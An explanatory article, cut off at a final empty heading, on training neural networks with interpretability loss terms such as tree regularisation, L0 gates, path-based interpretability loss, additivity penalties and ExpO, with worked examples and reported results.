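# Measures of interpretability as a loss term in neural network training

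## What it would take to train a network for interpretability

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns its inputs into its outputs. Neural networks are hard to interpret by most definitions. A network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic operations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions or billions of them. Training normally adjusts the weights only to reduce prediction error, so it doesn't favour a network that a person could understand over one with the same error that nobody could. In a line of research that took shape around 2016 and 2017, researchers define a number that is lower when a network is easier to understand, then train the network to reduce that number along with the prediction error.

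A case described in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) illustrates the practical worry behind this work. A model for predicting death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less at risk than others. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model for triage would have cut back the treatment that produced the pattern. A test on more records of the same kind would have counted the ratings as correct, but someone able to read the model could have spotted the rule and removed it.

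### The combined objective

The usual training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the task loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. For classification, the standard task loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer.

Suppose a small spam filter checks whether a message contains a link and whether it arrived at night. The filter multiplies each answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) by a weight, adds the results to get a sum s, and converts s into a probability of spam with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With weights of 0.80 for the link and 0.05 for the night arrival, a message that meets both conditions gets a sum of 0.85 and a spam probability of about 0.70. If the message is spam, the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36.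 If it is not, the filter gave the correct answer a probability of only about 0.30, and the loss is about 1.21.

Say the message is spam. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Here both slopes are 0.70 − 1 = −0.30, so raising either weight slightly lowers the loss, and gradient descent raises both. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.83 and 0.08, the probability rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34. Real training repeats this step many times, each time on a batch of many examples.

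To train for interpretability as well, researchers add a second quantity:

total loss = task loss + λ × Ω

Ω (omega) is the interpretability term, a number that is lower when the network counts as more interpretable. λ (lambda) is the trade-off parameter, which sets how much the task loss may rise in exchange for a lower Ω. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Researchers disagree about how to choose λ and whether a fixed limit on Ω would work better. *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (2022) uses the formula in close to its plainest form, adding to cross-entropy λ times a penalty on how strongly the network's neurons react to small random changes in the input. Its method gently continues training an already trained classifier with the new loss, so the extra term need not be present from the beginning.

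Whether Ω can fall without raising the task loss much depends on how many different networks fit the data about equally well. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that deep networks often have several solutions of similar accuracy, so training might find one that is easier to interpret without losing accuracy. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, instead describes the extra term as limiting how fully the network can learn its task. This must hold at least weakly on the training data, since no added term can bring the task loss below the minimum available without it. On new data, the term may improve accuracy because a restricted network has less scope to memorise noise. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2019) reports slightly better accuracy with its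 term than without it.

Ω has to meet four requirements. It must be a number, which rules out a reviewer's remark that the model "seems sensible". It must be computable many thousands of times during training, which rules out a study with forty clinicians, even if the study produces a number. It must have a useful gradient, which shows how small changes to the weights would lower Ω. And it must track what people can understand, or training will produce networks that score well but are no easier to understand. The sum of the squared weights, which engineers have long penalised to improve prediction, meets the first three requirements, but Wu and colleagues point out that such penalties do not guarantee better interpretability.

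### When a natural measure has no useful gradient

The number of nonzero weights, written L0, looks like a good choice for Ω because a network with fewer connections has less to read. The spam filter starts with two nonzero weights, so with λ = 0.1 its total loss is 0.36 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.56. Setting the small weight to zero would raise the task loss only to 0.37 and lower the count to 1, for a total of 0.47, so the one-weight filter is better under the combined objective.

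Gradient descent will not find this solution, because the count of nonzero weights is flat everywhere except at exactly zero, where it jumps and has no slope. Moving the small weight from 0.05 to 0.04, or even to 0.001, leaves the count at 2. The penalty therefore adds nothing to the gradient step, whether λ is 0.1 or 1,000, and the task loss keeps pushing the small weight up to 0.08. Trying every combination of weights to keep or drop quickly becomes impractical, since two weights allow four combinations but thirty allow more than a billion.

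Researchers have three ways to train for a measure that has no usable gradient. A smooth relaxation replaces the measure with a similar one that has a usable gradient. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) attaches a random gate to each weight and penalises the probability that the gate is open. A learned surrogate is a second, small network that predicts the measure from the main network's weights and provides a gradient for training. Wu and colleagues use one for a measure that comes from decision trees. A hard projection imposes the property after each training step. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) takes an ordinary step on the task loss and then sets all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero.

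The gates show how to give a flat measure a slope. Suppose the gate on the filter's large weight is open with probability 0.9 and the gate on its small weight with probability 0.5. The expected count of nonzero weights is 1.4. Lowering the 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the expected count to 1.3, so the measure now has a slope that training can use. The task loss needs a slope as well, and a gate that is either on or off does not provide one. Louizos and colleagues therefore draw each gate's value from a continuous distribution that extends a little beyond 0 and 1, and clip values outside that range to 0 or 1. A gate can then close completely, which removes its weight, while the probability of closing still varies smoothly. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) applies the same method to neural models of how materials respond to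 load, partly because many active parameters can make the learned response hard to interpret.

Each remedy has a drawback. A relaxation or a surrogate stands in for the true measure during training, so the true measure falls only to the extent that the two move together. A hard projection acts on the true count, but it replaces λ with a fixed limit. Gao and colleagues decide in advance what share of the weights may be nonzero, about one in a thousand in their sparsest models, and training reduces the task loss as far as it can within that limit.

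### What people can understand

None of this machinery helps make Ω track human understanding, and the field's first ideas about how to do that were informal. Lipton observed that interpretability had "no formal technical meaning" and that papers used the word for several distinct things. The most useful of these for training is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Because these steps can be counted, simulatability is already close to a numerical measure.

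Interpretability cannot yet be measured with a single number. Lipton separates the total size of a model from the work needed for a single prediction, and the two can differ greatly. A decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, may contain 511 questions and still reach every answer in nine. He also does not call any type of model inherently interpretable, since a deep enough tree or a linear model with enough inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

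Others reject the link with size altogether. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) counts both a deep decision tree and the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, because they are expressed in terms the reader knows, even if the reader finds them overwhelming. On this account, measures of size mostly show whether an explanation is efficient to read. Choosing Ω therefore means choosing a definition of interpretability. A penalty on the number of steps is directly relevant if interpretability means simulatability, but only marginally relevant under the survey's definition.

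Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, offer a broader definition, the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", and then turn to how anyone could test for it. They distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. Doctors make diagnoses with the system's help, for instance, and the experimenter checks whether the explanations lead them to catch more errors.
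- In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, and lay people will often serve. A participant might see an explanation and an input and have to work out what the model's output will be.
- In functionally-grounded evaluation there are no people at all. A formal proxy, such as sparsity or the depth of a tree, stands in for the quality of the explanation.

Only a functionally-grounded measure can ordinarily run inside a training loop. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider these measures most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the proxy, and they expected the proxies to be discrete and often non-differentiable, as the weight count is. The requirements on Ω therefore conflict, because the most direct evidence comes from doctors at work and is the hardest to compute, whereas a weight count can be computed instantly but involves no evidence from doctors.

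Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to goals that matter but are hard to state formally, such as ethics or legality in a hiring system, and Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly trace it to an incomplete statement of the problem. It therefore seems odd to try to meet that demand with another formula. The best reply is that Ω only has to produce a network in which a person can check for fairness or safety, which is a more modest goal than expressing those properties in the formula itself. Lipton also lists richer loss functions, such as ones with penalties that induce sparsity, among the promising directions for future work.

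Researchers still do not agree on terms. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on explainable AI, finds no consensus even on what constitutes an explanation, and the 34 responses to its survey of researchers listed 40 distinct methods. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, notes that some authors still separate interpretability from explainability while others use the words interchangeably. A designer of loss terms would be sensible to follow Lipton by choosing one specific meaning, stating it, and claiming interpretability only in that sense.

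### Explaining a finished network or changing its training

Most work on interpretability tries to extract rules or patterns from a network that has already been trained. Zhang and colleagues call these methods passive in their survey. Active methods change the architecture or the training process to make the network easier to interpret, most commonly by adding a term to the loss, which the survey calls an "interpretability loss".

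The large practical advantage of passive methods is that they apply to most existing networks and don't reduce accuracy, because they change nothing in the network. The argument against relying on them is that ordinary training does nothing to encourage the structure they are designed to find. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, illustrate this with probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activity to test whether it contains some piece of information. An accurate probe shows that the information is available, but not that the network uses it. The team, from the company Guide Labs, trained an eight-billion-parameter language model with interpretability terms alongside the language task, so training for interpretability is no longer confined to small classifiers. The claims that its drawbacks are small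 are the company's own.

The argument shows that passive methods lack a guarantee, but not that an extra loss term supplies one. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) state in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that a penalty in the loss only encourages the desired property, and that a guarantee requires building the property into the architecture. Madsen and colleagues do both, using a concept bottleneck, which is a layer whose units stand for named human concepts and through which predictions pass. Active methods also require a new training run, or at least further training, so they cannot be applied to a network that someone else has trained and will not release.

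Researchers have proposed several kinds of quantity for Ω. One is closeness to a small, simple model, such as how short a decision tree can be while still reproducing the network's predictions. Another is the accuracy and stability of explanations, meaning how well a simple account of the network's behaviour around one input matches its actual outputs, and how little that account changes for similar inputs. A third is sparsity, measured as the number of nonzero weights or the number of connections in the smallest circuit (part of the network) that suffices for one behaviour. A fourth is a score based on people's ratings and performance, either measured directly or predicted by a trained model.

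## Closeness to a small, simple model

On one view, a neural network is interpretable to the extent that a small model, one that a person can work through by hand, reproduces its outputs. A person cannot step through a network with thousands of weights, but most people can follow a flowchart of five yes-or-no questions. If the flowchart gives the same answers as the network, following it is nearly as good as following the network. This definition applies Lipton's idea of simulatability to the small model instead of the network itself.

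A simple model that stands in for a network can be too large to follow, or it can disagree with the network too often to describe it accurately. The share of inputs on which the two agree is the stand-in's fidelity. A flowchart with ten thousand questions is too large to help a reader, even if its fidelity is perfect. The best-known interpretability term of this kind addresses both problems by fitting the stand-in closely to the network and penalising its size.

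### Tree regularisation

The 2017 paper *Beyond Sparsity* introduced this term under the name tree regularisation. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, developed it further and tested it on medical, speech and image data. To compute Ω for a network, they:

1. run the network on a fixed set of N reference inputs and round each predicted probability to yes or no;
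2. fit a decision tree to those answers;
3. count, for each input, the questions on the path from the top of the tree to the answer;
4. average the counts.

In symbols, Ω(θ) = (1/N) × Σ PathLength(T, xₙ), where θ is all the network's weights, T is the tree that imitates the network, and xₙ is the n-th of the N reference inputs. The tree learns from the network's answers rather than the correct ones, so it also copies the network's mistakes.

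For one toy task, Wu and colleagues generated 100 sequences of 50 time steps, with 14 on-or-off features at each step. The correct label is yes only when the first feature is on and a hidden process is in the first of its five states. The network was a gated recurrent unit, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. With λ = 1,000, the tree that imitated the network had three questions. The tree labeled 2,546 of the 5,000 time steps after one question, 1,744 after two and 710 after three, so Ω was (2,546 × 1 + 1,744 × 2 + 710 × 3) / 5,000, or about 1.63. With λ = 1, the tree had nine questions and used up to eight of them on a single input, and Ω was about 2.96.

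The three-question tree predicts yes if the first and fourth features are on and the fifth is off. Wu and colleagues describe this as recovering the true rule, which slightly overstates the result. The hidden state isn't among the features, so the tree relies on a visible sign of it. The fourth feature is on only half the time in the relevant state, so the rule misses about half of the true cases. The network's yes predictions fell accordingly, from 1,103 at λ = 1 to 587 at λ = 1,000. The strong penalty made the network simpler partly by causing it to miss the harder cases.

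Lipton distinguishes the work needed for one prediction from the total size of the model. Wu and colleagues penalised the first, measured as the average number of questions per prediction. When they tried penalising the total number of questions in the tree, training tended to jump from large, accurate trees to tiny, inaccurate ones with little in between, and the total was harder to predict from the network's weights. The average suits a user who checks one prediction at a time. An auditor looking for a bad rule anywhere in the model, such as the one about asthma and pneumonia, has to read every branch, so the total size matters more.

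### Predicting the path length from the weights

Like the count of nonzero weights, the path length has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every rounded answer, and so the tree, as it was. Wu and colleagues therefore train a surrogate network, Ω̂, to estimate it. They choose the surrogate's own weights ξ to minimise

Σⱼ (Ω(θⱼ) − Ω̂(θⱼ; ξ))² + ε‖ξ‖²

Each θⱼ is a complete set of weights for the main network, and Ω(θⱼ) is the true path length of the tree fitted to it. The last term is a small penalty that keeps ξ from growing large. Ordinary training supplies the examples, because every gradient step produces a new set of weights. Gradient descent can then minimize the task loss + λ × Ω̂(θ) for the main network, because the surrogate Ω̂ is a smooth function of θ.

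In the medical and speech experiments, the team retrained the surrogate every 25 steps on 100 sets of weights. Early in training, the surrogate can have too few examples to learn from, so the team added random sets of weights and weights from fresh training runs. Later, old examples can stop matching the current network, so the team kept only recent ones. In a harder version of the method, with several surrogates at once, blends of recent weight sets worked better than random ones and cut the surrogate's mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. In a separate comparison, removing the randomness from the tree-fitting program cut the error from 0.116 to 0.024.

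These repairs were enough for networks with hundreds of units. But the surrogate takes every weight of the main network as an input, so the design would be hard to extend to a model with billions of weights. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method lacks the theoretical guarantees of simpler penalties because it relies on a surrogate. They argue that in practice, if the surrogate steers training wrong for a few steps, the next retraining of the surrogate corrects it.

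### Accuracy at a given path length

Wu and colleagues compared the path-length penalty with the two standard penalties on weights, the sum of their absolute values (L1) and the sum of their squares (L2). They trained networks at many values of λ with each penalty, then fitted a tree to every trained network and measured the tree's path length. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

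| Task | Data | Result of tree regularisation against L1 and L2 | Fidelity of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy sequences | 100 sequences, 14 features | AUC near 0.9 at path length 10; L1 and L2 need over 25 | 88% |
| Sepsis, five outcomes | 11,786 intensive-care patients, 35 hourly measurements | AUC higher by 0.05 to 0.15 at path lengths 20 to 30 | 81% to 93% |
| HIV, low count of CD4 immune cells | 53,236 patients, 40 features | AUC higher by 0.03 to 0.15 at path lengths 10 to 15 | 84% |
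| HIV, other outcomes | The same patients | AUC higher by 0.03 to 0.09 at path lengths 20 to 30 | 88% to 93% |
| Speech, detecting sounds such as "b" and "d" | 6,303 recordings from 630 speakers, 26 features | AUC higher by 0.05 to 0.15 at path lengths 20 to 30 | 85% |

The gains are real, but many of them come at path lengths too long for a person to follow easily. Wu and colleagues estimate that a person may be able to simulate a tree with a path length of up to 10, but that simulating one beyond 20 would be extremely difficult or impossible. On sepsis, they found networks that beat the alternatives at path lengths of 10 or below. On speech, they could only reduce the path length from 60 to 30 before accuracy fell too much, and they accept that 30 is still not interpretable.

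A sepsis specialist who read some of the trees found the one for mechanical ventilation sensible, since its questions concerned breathing. The tree for death in hospital puzzled him because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. Interpretability is supposed to allow this kind of checking, but one specialist's reading is weak evidence that shorter paths help people in general.

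The trees also need to be reproducible for people to rely on them. On the toy task with a strong penalty, seven of ten training runs from different starting weights produced trees with identical structure, and the other three trees shared most of that structure. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely in size and shape.

### A separate tree for each kind of case

A single short tree may not exist for a varied population. Doctors do not expect one set of rules to cover surgical and cardiac patients, and Wu and colleagues build the same idea into a regional version of the measure. Experts first divide the inputs into R regions. The program then fits a separate tree to the network's answers in each region, which gives path lengths Ω₁ to Ω_R, and the penalty is the largest of them:

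Ω_regional(θ) = max(Ω₁(θ), …, Ω_R(θ))

If the penalty is the sum of the regions' path lengths, training can lower it by making one region trivial. A network that gives the same prediction to every patient in a region has a path length of zero there, but it is useless to those patients. If the penalty is the maximum path length, simplifying a region that is already simple does not lower it.

The maximum caused trouble of its own. Training would shorten the tree in one region while another grew, then reverse, and make little progress. The team replaced it with sparsemax, a function that spreads its attention over the few largest values and gives the rest a weight of exactly zero. For regions with path lengths of 5, 4.8 and 2, sparsemax gives weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The more common softmax function would give the simplest region a weight of about 0.03, so training would still push it towards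 triviality. (The paper calls the sparsemax version "L0", which has nothing to do with counting nonzero weights.)

Wu and colleagues tested the regional penalty on four public datasets about bank marketing, telescope signals, incomes and wine, with five regions in each. It gave the most accurate models at path lengths between about 3 and 8, depending on the dataset. A person can manage paths of this length, so the result is more useful than most of those in the table, though the reader has five trees to learn. On the sepsis data, the researchers grouped patients by severity of organ failure. For the most severely ill group, a tree with one question, about the patient's level of consciousness, approximated the network's predictions on ventilation. Trees agreed with the network on 88% to 91% of cases across the six datasets. A physician who reviewed nine of the sepsis trees said the regions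 matched how he already thought about patients, and suggested dividing them further by whether they were on a ventilator.

### Counting how good each step is

Measured by path length, trees of the same shape are equally easy to follow. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample with 50 iris flowers from two species. It compares two trees that each have three questions and misclassify two flowers. Every flower passes through two questions in either tree, so the average path length is 2 for both. In one tree, the first question separates the species well. In the other, the first question leaves many errors for the later questions to correct, so a reader who learns the tree from the top down starts with a rule that looks wrong.

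To capture the difference, Bertsimas and colleagues describe a model as the end of a path of interpretable steps. A step is a small change that a person can take in at once, such as adding a question to a tree or changing one coefficient in a linear formula. The path starts from the simplest model available, for example a formula whose coefficients are all zero. Each model m along the way has a cost c(m), its prediction error. If a path has K steps and passes through models m₁ to m_K, its interpretability loss is

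L_γ = γc(m₁) + γ²c(m₂) + … + γᴷc(m_K)

The loss of a model is the lowest loss of any path that leads to it. The positive parameter γ sets how much later steps count compared with earlier ones.

The team derives the formula from two conditions that it thinks any reasonable measure should satisfy, and calls measures that satisfy them coherent. First, two paths with the same errors at every step must have the same loss. Second, if one path's error is no higher than another's at every step, its loss must be no higher. Steps after the end of a path count as zero error, so dropping the last step can never make a path less interpretable.

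Their main example predicts a child's age from height and weight. All three quantities are rescaled, and the best-fitting formula is

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

with a mean squared error of 0.25. The negative coefficient for weight is confusing, because heavier children tend to be older. It arises because height and weight are closely correlated (0.9) and the formula corrects one with the other. Someone explaining the formula could introduce either coefficient first, or could begin with a smaller coefficient for height and adjust it later. The errors for all three paths come from the same team's companion paper, *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (2019).

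| Path | Coefficients (height, weight) after each step | Error after each step | Loss at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height first | (2.12, 0), (2.12, −0.94) | 1.13, 0.25 | 1.38 |
| Weight first | (0, −0.94), (2.12, −0.94) | 4.74, 0.25 | 4.99 |
| Height, weight, height again | (1.70, 0), (1.70, −0.94), (2.12, −0.94) | 0.60, 0.43, 0.25 | 1.28 |

Both two-step paths end at the same formula, which has an error of 0.25. Starting with weight is much worse because the first step gives a formula that predicts lower ages for heavier children. Its error is 4.74, more than twice the 2.04 from setting both coefficients to zero. Counting steps does not distinguish the two paths, but any coherent measure must rate the height-first path at least as highly as the weight-first path.

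The three-step path has the lowest loss at γ = 1 because its much better first formula makes up for the extra step. The ranking changes at a γ of about 1.14, and at γ = 2 the height-first path has a loss of 3.26, compared with 4.92 for the three-step path.

Bertsimas and colleagues prove that as γ grows without limit, the models with the fewest steps become the most interpretable, with ties broken by lower error. For linear formulas this recovers sparsity, the count of nonzero coefficients. They also prove that as γ approaches zero, the first step matters most, then the second, and so on, which favours models built greedily, taking the best available improvement at each step. In the age example, the greedy choice has an error of 0.42 after one step and 0.39 after two, compared with 0.25 for the best formula. The familiar measures of size are therefore special cases of one family, with the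 choice of γ left implicit.

Under the formula's conditions, only the errors along the path matter, so a step that adds a child's height and a step that adds an obscure composite score are equally interpretable if they reduce the error equally. The loss also includes the error of the final model, so a model of noisy data gets a worse score than an equally simple model of clean data. The loss is a good measure of how gradually an explanation can build up to a model, but it doesn't measure whether the reader understands the parts.

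### Why gradients do not find the best path

Finding the best path means choosing which coefficient to change at each step. Gradient descent can move a coefficient from 1.70 to 1.71, but it can't move gradually from changing the coefficient for height to changing the one for weight. The number of steps must also be a whole number. With six features and ten steps, there are about 60 million possible sequences of choices.

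Once the sequence is fixed, finding the best values for a linear formula is an easy, smooth problem. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore search over sequences and solve this problem for each one. For up to about ten features and ten steps, a commercial solver can find the best path with certainty. On a dataset of 100 occupations with six features, it took about five seconds. A faster method picks one or two steps at random, tries every feature in those positions and keeps the best result. When it changed two steps at a time, it found the same optimum in 0.02 seconds.

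In one example, the method updated a formula that predicted school test scores in California from only the share of pupils with subsidised lunches. Four changes, each to a single coefficient, reduced the error from 0.122 to 0.097, close to the minimum of 0.095. The first change, which added the district's average income, did not visibly reduce the error but set up later changes that did. A greedy method would not have allowed that first change.

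Bertsimas and colleagues define their steps for linear formulas, trees and clusters, so their loss does not apply directly to a neural network. If a step changes one weight, the path to a trained network passes through thousands or millions of intermediate networks that no one can interpret. The loss could measure the interpretability of a small model that stands in for the network, but a training method would then need a surrogate for the loss, just as tree regularisation uses one for path length.

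### Closeness to a sum of one-feature curves

A different choice of simple model avoids the need for a surrogate. In an additive model, each feature makes its own contribution and the prediction is the total:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d)

A reader can plot each feature's contribution as a curve, look up the values for a given case and add them. The model cannot contain interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) proposes a loss term that measures how far an ordinary network is from this additive form.

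Take two inputs, x and x̃, and swap the value of feature i between them to get two new inputs, x⁽ⁱ⁾ and x̃⁽ⁱ⁾. The quadrilateral residual is

Qᵢ = f(x) − f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(x̃⁽ⁱ⁾) + f(x̃)

Suppose a network predicts house prices from local income and number of rooms, and the two houses are (3, 5) and (6, 7). Swapping income gives (6, 5) and (3, 7). If the network computes 2 × income + rooms, then Q = 11 − 17 − 13 + 19 = 0. If it computes income × rooms, then Q = 15 − 30 − 21 + 42 = 6. In an additive model, every contribution appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so Q is always zero. Di Cecco also proves that a model is additive if Q is zero for every pair of inputs and every feature.

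Ω is the average of Q² over random pairs of training examples and a few randomly chosen features. It needs only four runs of the network per pair and has a usable gradient. Because Q compares points that are some distance apart, it can detect interactions in the many networks that are piecewise linear. The mixed second derivative, a more obvious test, misses these interactions because it is zero within each linear piece, and the interactions occur at the boundaries between pieces.

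Di Cecco tested the penalty on a dataset of 20,433 Californian neighbourhoods, using a small network that predicted house values from eight features. At λ = 0.1, the penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the mean squared error by only 0.008, from 0.370. Stronger penalties reduced the interaction from 0.86 to 0.0001, about as low as the random sampling can measure, but the error rose to 0.470. The network then explained about 64% of the variation in house values, down from about 72% without the penalty. On three clinical datasets, every additive method he tried was more accurate than the unrestricted network.

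He also reports, across four datasets, that the size of an interaction in an ordinary network barely predicted whether the network would keep it when trained with the penalty. If that holds up, ranking a finished network's interactions by size is a poor guide to which ones the task needs, which matters when choosing between explaining a finished network and changing its training.

The evidence comes from one recent paper on small networks and tabular data. The measure doesn't penalise jagged curves or a large number of features, so an additive model with 200 features would score perfectly even though a reader would have 200 charts to study. The pairs come from the training data, so interactions can remain in regions the data do not cover.

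### Why not use the simple model itself?

If a short tree reproduces the network, a hospital could use the tree instead. A commenter raised this point with Barnett, whose forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* had recommended tree regularisation as a starting point for AI safety research. Barnett replied that the hope was to combine a neural network's performance with an understandable interpretation, and conceded that tree regularisation did not achieve this.

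Wu and colleagues found that tree-regularised networks were more accurate than ordinary decision trees at short path lengths across their sequence tasks. On two sets of small images, an unrestricted network was more accurate than ordinary trees by over ten percentage points, and tree-regularised networks fell between the two. Their advantage over ordinary trees shrinks as the penalty weight λ rises, because a strongly penalised network behaves like a tree and is about as accurate as one.

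The hospital could also discard the network and use only the tree that imitates it. On one of the sepsis tasks, trees that imitated a regularised network were more accurate at moderate path lengths than trees of similar size trained directly on the patients' records. Tree regularisation is then a method for training better trees, and fidelity to the network no longer matters because the tree makes the decisions. Di Cecco similarly prunes a penalised network until it is exactly additive, and reports no loss of accuracy compared with a network built to be additive from the start.

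A hospital that keeps the network has a harder problem, because the tree does not always match it. When predicting deaths in hospital, the two disagreed on 19% of cases. Wu and colleagues regard some disagreement as desirable, since the network is supposed to do better than the tree on difficult cases, and they point out that a user can run both and take extra care when they differ. But when the two give the same yes-or-no answer, both are right or both are wrong. Any advantage the network has in its yes-or-no answers must therefore come from the cases where they differ, which the tree does not explain.

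The commenter's other objection was a reply to Barnett, who had pointed out that the penalty falls on large trees and that small ones are interpretable. The commenter accepted this but argued that a complex task such as image classification would still produce only large trees if the accuracy was to be decent. The speech and image experiments both support the objection. In the image experiments, the team could not use pixels as the tree's questions because readers could not interpret a tree built on them. They used the average brightness of boxes within the image instead, and expect that this would not be enough for richer images.

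Barnett's more general proposal was to compare the network during training with known interpretable algorithms of any kind, and penalise it heavily if none of them approximated it well. These algorithms could include decision trees or Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to choose a move by sampling many possible continuations. No person could carry out Monte Carlo tree search in reasonable time, so it fails Lipton's test, but people understand how it works. Barnett therefore suggested a different test, theory simulatability, which an algorithm passes if a person who has studied it for a few hours can then run it with only a pen and blank paper, however long that takes. Memorising a table of weights would not be feasible, so the person would have to understand the method. The commenter observed that large decision trees fail this test too, because nobody would remember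 all the questions.

Barnett also criticised the training time, which tree regularisation nearly doubled. Retraining the surrogate less often would largely solve this. On the speech data, a pass through the training set took 3,977 seconds with the surrogate and 2,116 without, but Wu and colleagues calculate that the average would fall to 2,191 if they retrained the surrogate only once every 25 passes.

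The larger obstacle is that nobody has a list of interpretable algorithms to compare a network with, or a general way to compute how close it is to each. A measure of closeness would also have to compare more than outputs, because Barnett's concern was whether a system is running "bad cognitive policies", and a network could choose the same moves as a search algorithm on every test position without searching.

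## Accuracy and stability of explanations

Someone whose loan application is rejected wants to know what would have changed the decision. An accurate account of how the network treats similar applications would be enough, even if nobody understood the network as a whole. On this view, a network can be as complex as the task requires, as long as explanations of its individual predictions are accurate around each input and stable across similar ones.

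The usual explanation is a linear formula that holds near one input. LIME, a widely used program, makes random variations of the input, runs the network on them and fits a formula to the outputs. Ordinary training does not ensure that the formula fits well. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) states that explanations of trained networks often lack both fidelity and robustness. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) added faint noise to an image of a handwritten digit. The predicted probability changed by at most 0.0001, but the explanations from several popular methods changed considerably.

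### Penalising the error of a local explanation

Plumb and colleagues train the network so that a linear formula will fit. Their method is called ExpO, short for explanation-based optimisation. To compute Ω for a training input x, they:

1. sample m points near x;
2. run the network f on each point;
3. fit the linear formula that comes closest to the outputs;
4. average the squared gaps between the formula and the outputs.

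The regularisation term is Ω(x) = (1/m) × Σ (f(x′ⱼ) − β·x′ⱼ)², where x′ⱼ is the j-th of m sampled points and β is the set of coefficients that minimises the sum. Training minimises the average of task loss + λ × Ω(x) over the training inputs. The term needs no surrogate because both the fitting step and the network are differentiable.

Suppose a network with one input computes f(x) = x². Samples around x = 1 at 0, 1 and 2 give outputs of 0, 1 and 4. The best-fitting line is 2x − 0.33, if an extra input fixed at 1 supplies the constant. It predicts −0.33, 1.67 and 3.67, so the gaps are 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33, and Ω, the mean squared gap, is about 0.22. With only two samples, Ω would be 0 because a line fits any two points exactly.

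If the network computes bx + wx² instead, Ω is 0.22 × w², whatever the value of b. Halving w from 1 to 0.5 cuts Ω to about 0.06. The term penalises bends in the function but not steepness. Standard measures of smoothness do penalise steepness, so a linear formula with large coefficients scores badly on them even though it is trivial to explain. Plumb and colleagues also found that ordinary L1 and L2 penalties on the weights had no effect on the quality of explanations.

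The computation needed for the fitting step grows with the cube of the number of features. A faster version varies one randomly chosen feature at a time. It halved the time per training step on a dataset of 515,345 songs with 90 features, but on average it improved explanations less.

Instability is the average of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖² over points x′ near x, where e(x) is the set of coefficients in the explanation at x. For f(x) = x², the line fitted to −1, 0 and 1 has a slope of 0, while the line fitted around x = 1 has a slope of 2. A move from 0 to 1 contributes 2² = 4 from the slope alone.

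Computing the stability of explanations during training would require running the explanation program repeatedly, so the stability variant of ExpO instead discourages the network's output from varying much near each training input. This is stricter than requiring stable explanations, because a steep straight line has the same explanation everywhere even though its output varies. Plumb and colleagues use the variant for images, where a single pixel means little to a reader. A workshop version of the paper, *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019), reports that the variant improved stability by orders of magnitude on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

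The main experiments used the fidelity term. The table compares networks trained with and without it, using LIME's explanations on test data. Lower is better in every column except the number of features.

| Data | Features | Prediction error | Explanation error | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 11 | 0.14 to 0.15 | 0.140 to 0.057 | 0.0047 to 0.0012 |
| Communities | 102 | 0.49 to 0.46 | 0.110 to 0.079 | 0.022 to 0.005 |
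| Red wine quality | 11 | 0.65 to 0.64 | 0.033 to 0.0025 | 0.0013 to 0.00007 |
| Release years of songs | 90 | 0.583 to 0.557 | 0.117 to 0.029 | 0.0368 to 0.0017 |

Adding interpretability measures to the training loss improved explanations with little or no drop in accuracy. On the task of predicting deaths in hospital from 9,104 patient records, accuracy did not change and the explanation measures improved by at least half. Explanations can also become shorter. For one house, LIME's formula for the ordinary network had 11 nonzero coefficients after rounding, compared with seven for a network trained with the version of the method that needs less computation.

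The accuracy of local explanations conflicts with path length, the measure used in tree regularisation. Plumb and colleagues found that LIME explains small decision trees badly. A tree's output jumps when an input crosses the threshold in one of the tree's questions, and a linear explanation cannot fit a jump. A three-question tree is therefore hard to explain with a local formula, even though path length ranks it among the most interpretable models. Training a network to resemble a tree could make its local explanations less accurate.

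### Whether people can use the explanations

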